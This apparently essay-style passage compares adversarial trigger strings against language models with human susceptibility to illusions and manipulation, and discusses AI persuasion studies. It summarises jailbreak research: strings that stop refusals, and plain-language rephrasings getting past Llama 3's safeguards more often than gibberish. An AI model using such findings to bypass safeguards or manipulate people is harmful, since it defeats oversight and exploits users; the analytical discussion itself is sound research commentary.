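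Written-out reasoning doesn't seem to have protected language models much either. In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, strings built for one task worked almost as often on the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-235B as on the ordinary version. This is weak evidence about people, because a model reasons through the same kind of token prediction that the string has already disturbed, while a person can stop reading and ask a friend.

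Some people worry more about values than about perception. A comment under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that the human implementation of human values may already have adversarial examples, and cites the work of Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that people aren't completely robust. The mild version of this worry is that people judge sensibly except in rare cases. The more alarming version is that they judge sensibly only in a small region of familiar situations, and almost at random everywhere else. An AI system honestly trying to find out what somebody wants could then come across one of these random judgments and take it seriously.

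Errors are harder to define for values than for image labels. A network that labels a panda a gibbon is wrong because the picture shows a panda. If a film changes what somebody cares about, there may be no similar fact to check the new values against. Two possible tests are whether the person would have approved of the change beforehand and whether they would approve of it after calm reflection, but these can give different answers. People also change their values for good reasons. So the evidence about altered photographs doesn't simply apply to values.

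### Ordinary tendencies, turned up

Another view is that human failures are more like attractors, the states that a system tends to settle into from many starting points, than like adversarial examples. Adversarial examples hardly matter unless a powerful adversary is looking for them, since nobody runs into them by chance. People go wrong through rumours, panics, grudges and obsessions even without an adversary.

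An attractor repairs itself. Let $x$ measure how far someone's state is from the attractor, and suppose that each exchange with other people halves the distance:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\, x_t$$

After ten exchanges, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains. A small disturbance doesn't help the person escape, because the same tendencies bring them back.

A meaningless trigger lacks this property. Imagine a 20-symbol pattern that makes whoever sees it copy it out for the next person, and suppose that people copy each symbol correctly 95% of the time. The probability that the whole pattern survives is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, after one copying and 0.6% after five. A rumour can change its wording at every step and still spread, because each listener restores it to something that makes sense. The most contagious ideas and the most persistent ones would therefore look like exaggerated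 forms of familiar human weaknesses.

This is a good reason to doubt that a meaningless stimulus could spread from person to person like a virus. It leaves open whether one could work once, on one viewer, with a machine supplying perfect copies. Langford's stencil doesn't rely on its victims to pass it on. But defenders' examples of existing manipulation, such as cults and addictive social media, fit the attractor view better than the trigger view. They work through loneliness, anger or the wish to belong, which existed long before anybody tried to exploit them.

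### Whether the strings show that models don't understand language

Some people would conclude from trigger strings that language models don't understand language and only follow statistical patterns in it. They might argue that nobody who understood a request would change their answer because of a row of brackets and broken words, whereas models do change theirs.

The reasoning assumes that real understanding would prevent such failures, but people are a counterexample. The people who misheard words in Guan and Valiant's videos understood English. People who can see and use a ruler still misjudge the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines. In each case, an odd input shows how an ability works and where it fails, but the person still has the ability. Linguists similarly distinguish knowing a language from using it without mistakes.

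A model that responds to one of these strings also hasn't always missed something. Models solved many of Duan and colleagues' arithmetic problems from text that most people would give up on, so if anything they found more in it than a human reader would. A string that stops a refusal may also leave the model's grasp of the request intact, since the model goes on to answer that same request.

The sceptics have a better case if they claim only that models process language differently from people, and there is good evidence for that. The work of Rakotonirina and colleagues suggests that a model's predictions depend only loosely on grammar, and brackets in a prompt can change whether a chatbot refuses, while a person would ignore them. Whether this difference amounts to a lack of understanding depends on what one means by understanding, and studying trigger strings can't settle that.

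No one can consistently use trigger strings to argue both that people have similar triggers and that models don't understand. The first argument assumes that models and brains are alike in the relevant way, while the second assumes that a brain with real understanding would be immune.

### Persuasion as the easier route

An attacker who wants to influence people doesn't need a meaningless stimulus if meaningful ones work well enough. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) report that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This ratio doesn't show how many people were persuaded. If canvassers persuaded 2% of the people they approached, for example, an AI system that did three times as well would still fail with 94%. But giving money is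 an action that the designer of the appeal chooses in advance, and none of the altered pictures achieved anything similar.

Persuasion is also easier to optimise than a flicker pattern. An attacker can start from the thousands of arguments and appeals in ordinary language that are known to move people, rather than from noise. Success is simple to measure by checking whether the target gave the money or changed their mind. The defender's task is harder, because a filter that blocks everything persuasive would also block good advice, and no simple test separates manipulation from useful information.

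Attacks on models have moved in a similar direction. In one comparison by Hofer and colleagues, deceptive instructions in plain language worked about twice as often as gibberish, and requests rephrased in ordinary language often got past Llama 3, while almost no gibberish did. So the weakness that models and people share is for messages that make sense to them.

This makes the five-step argument less important. Sohl-Dickstein fears that a system could make him addicted or outraged, or sell him a drink. Stories, jokes, flattery and false claims aimed at what he already cares about could do any of these, so his fear may be justified even if no meaningless trigger for people exists.
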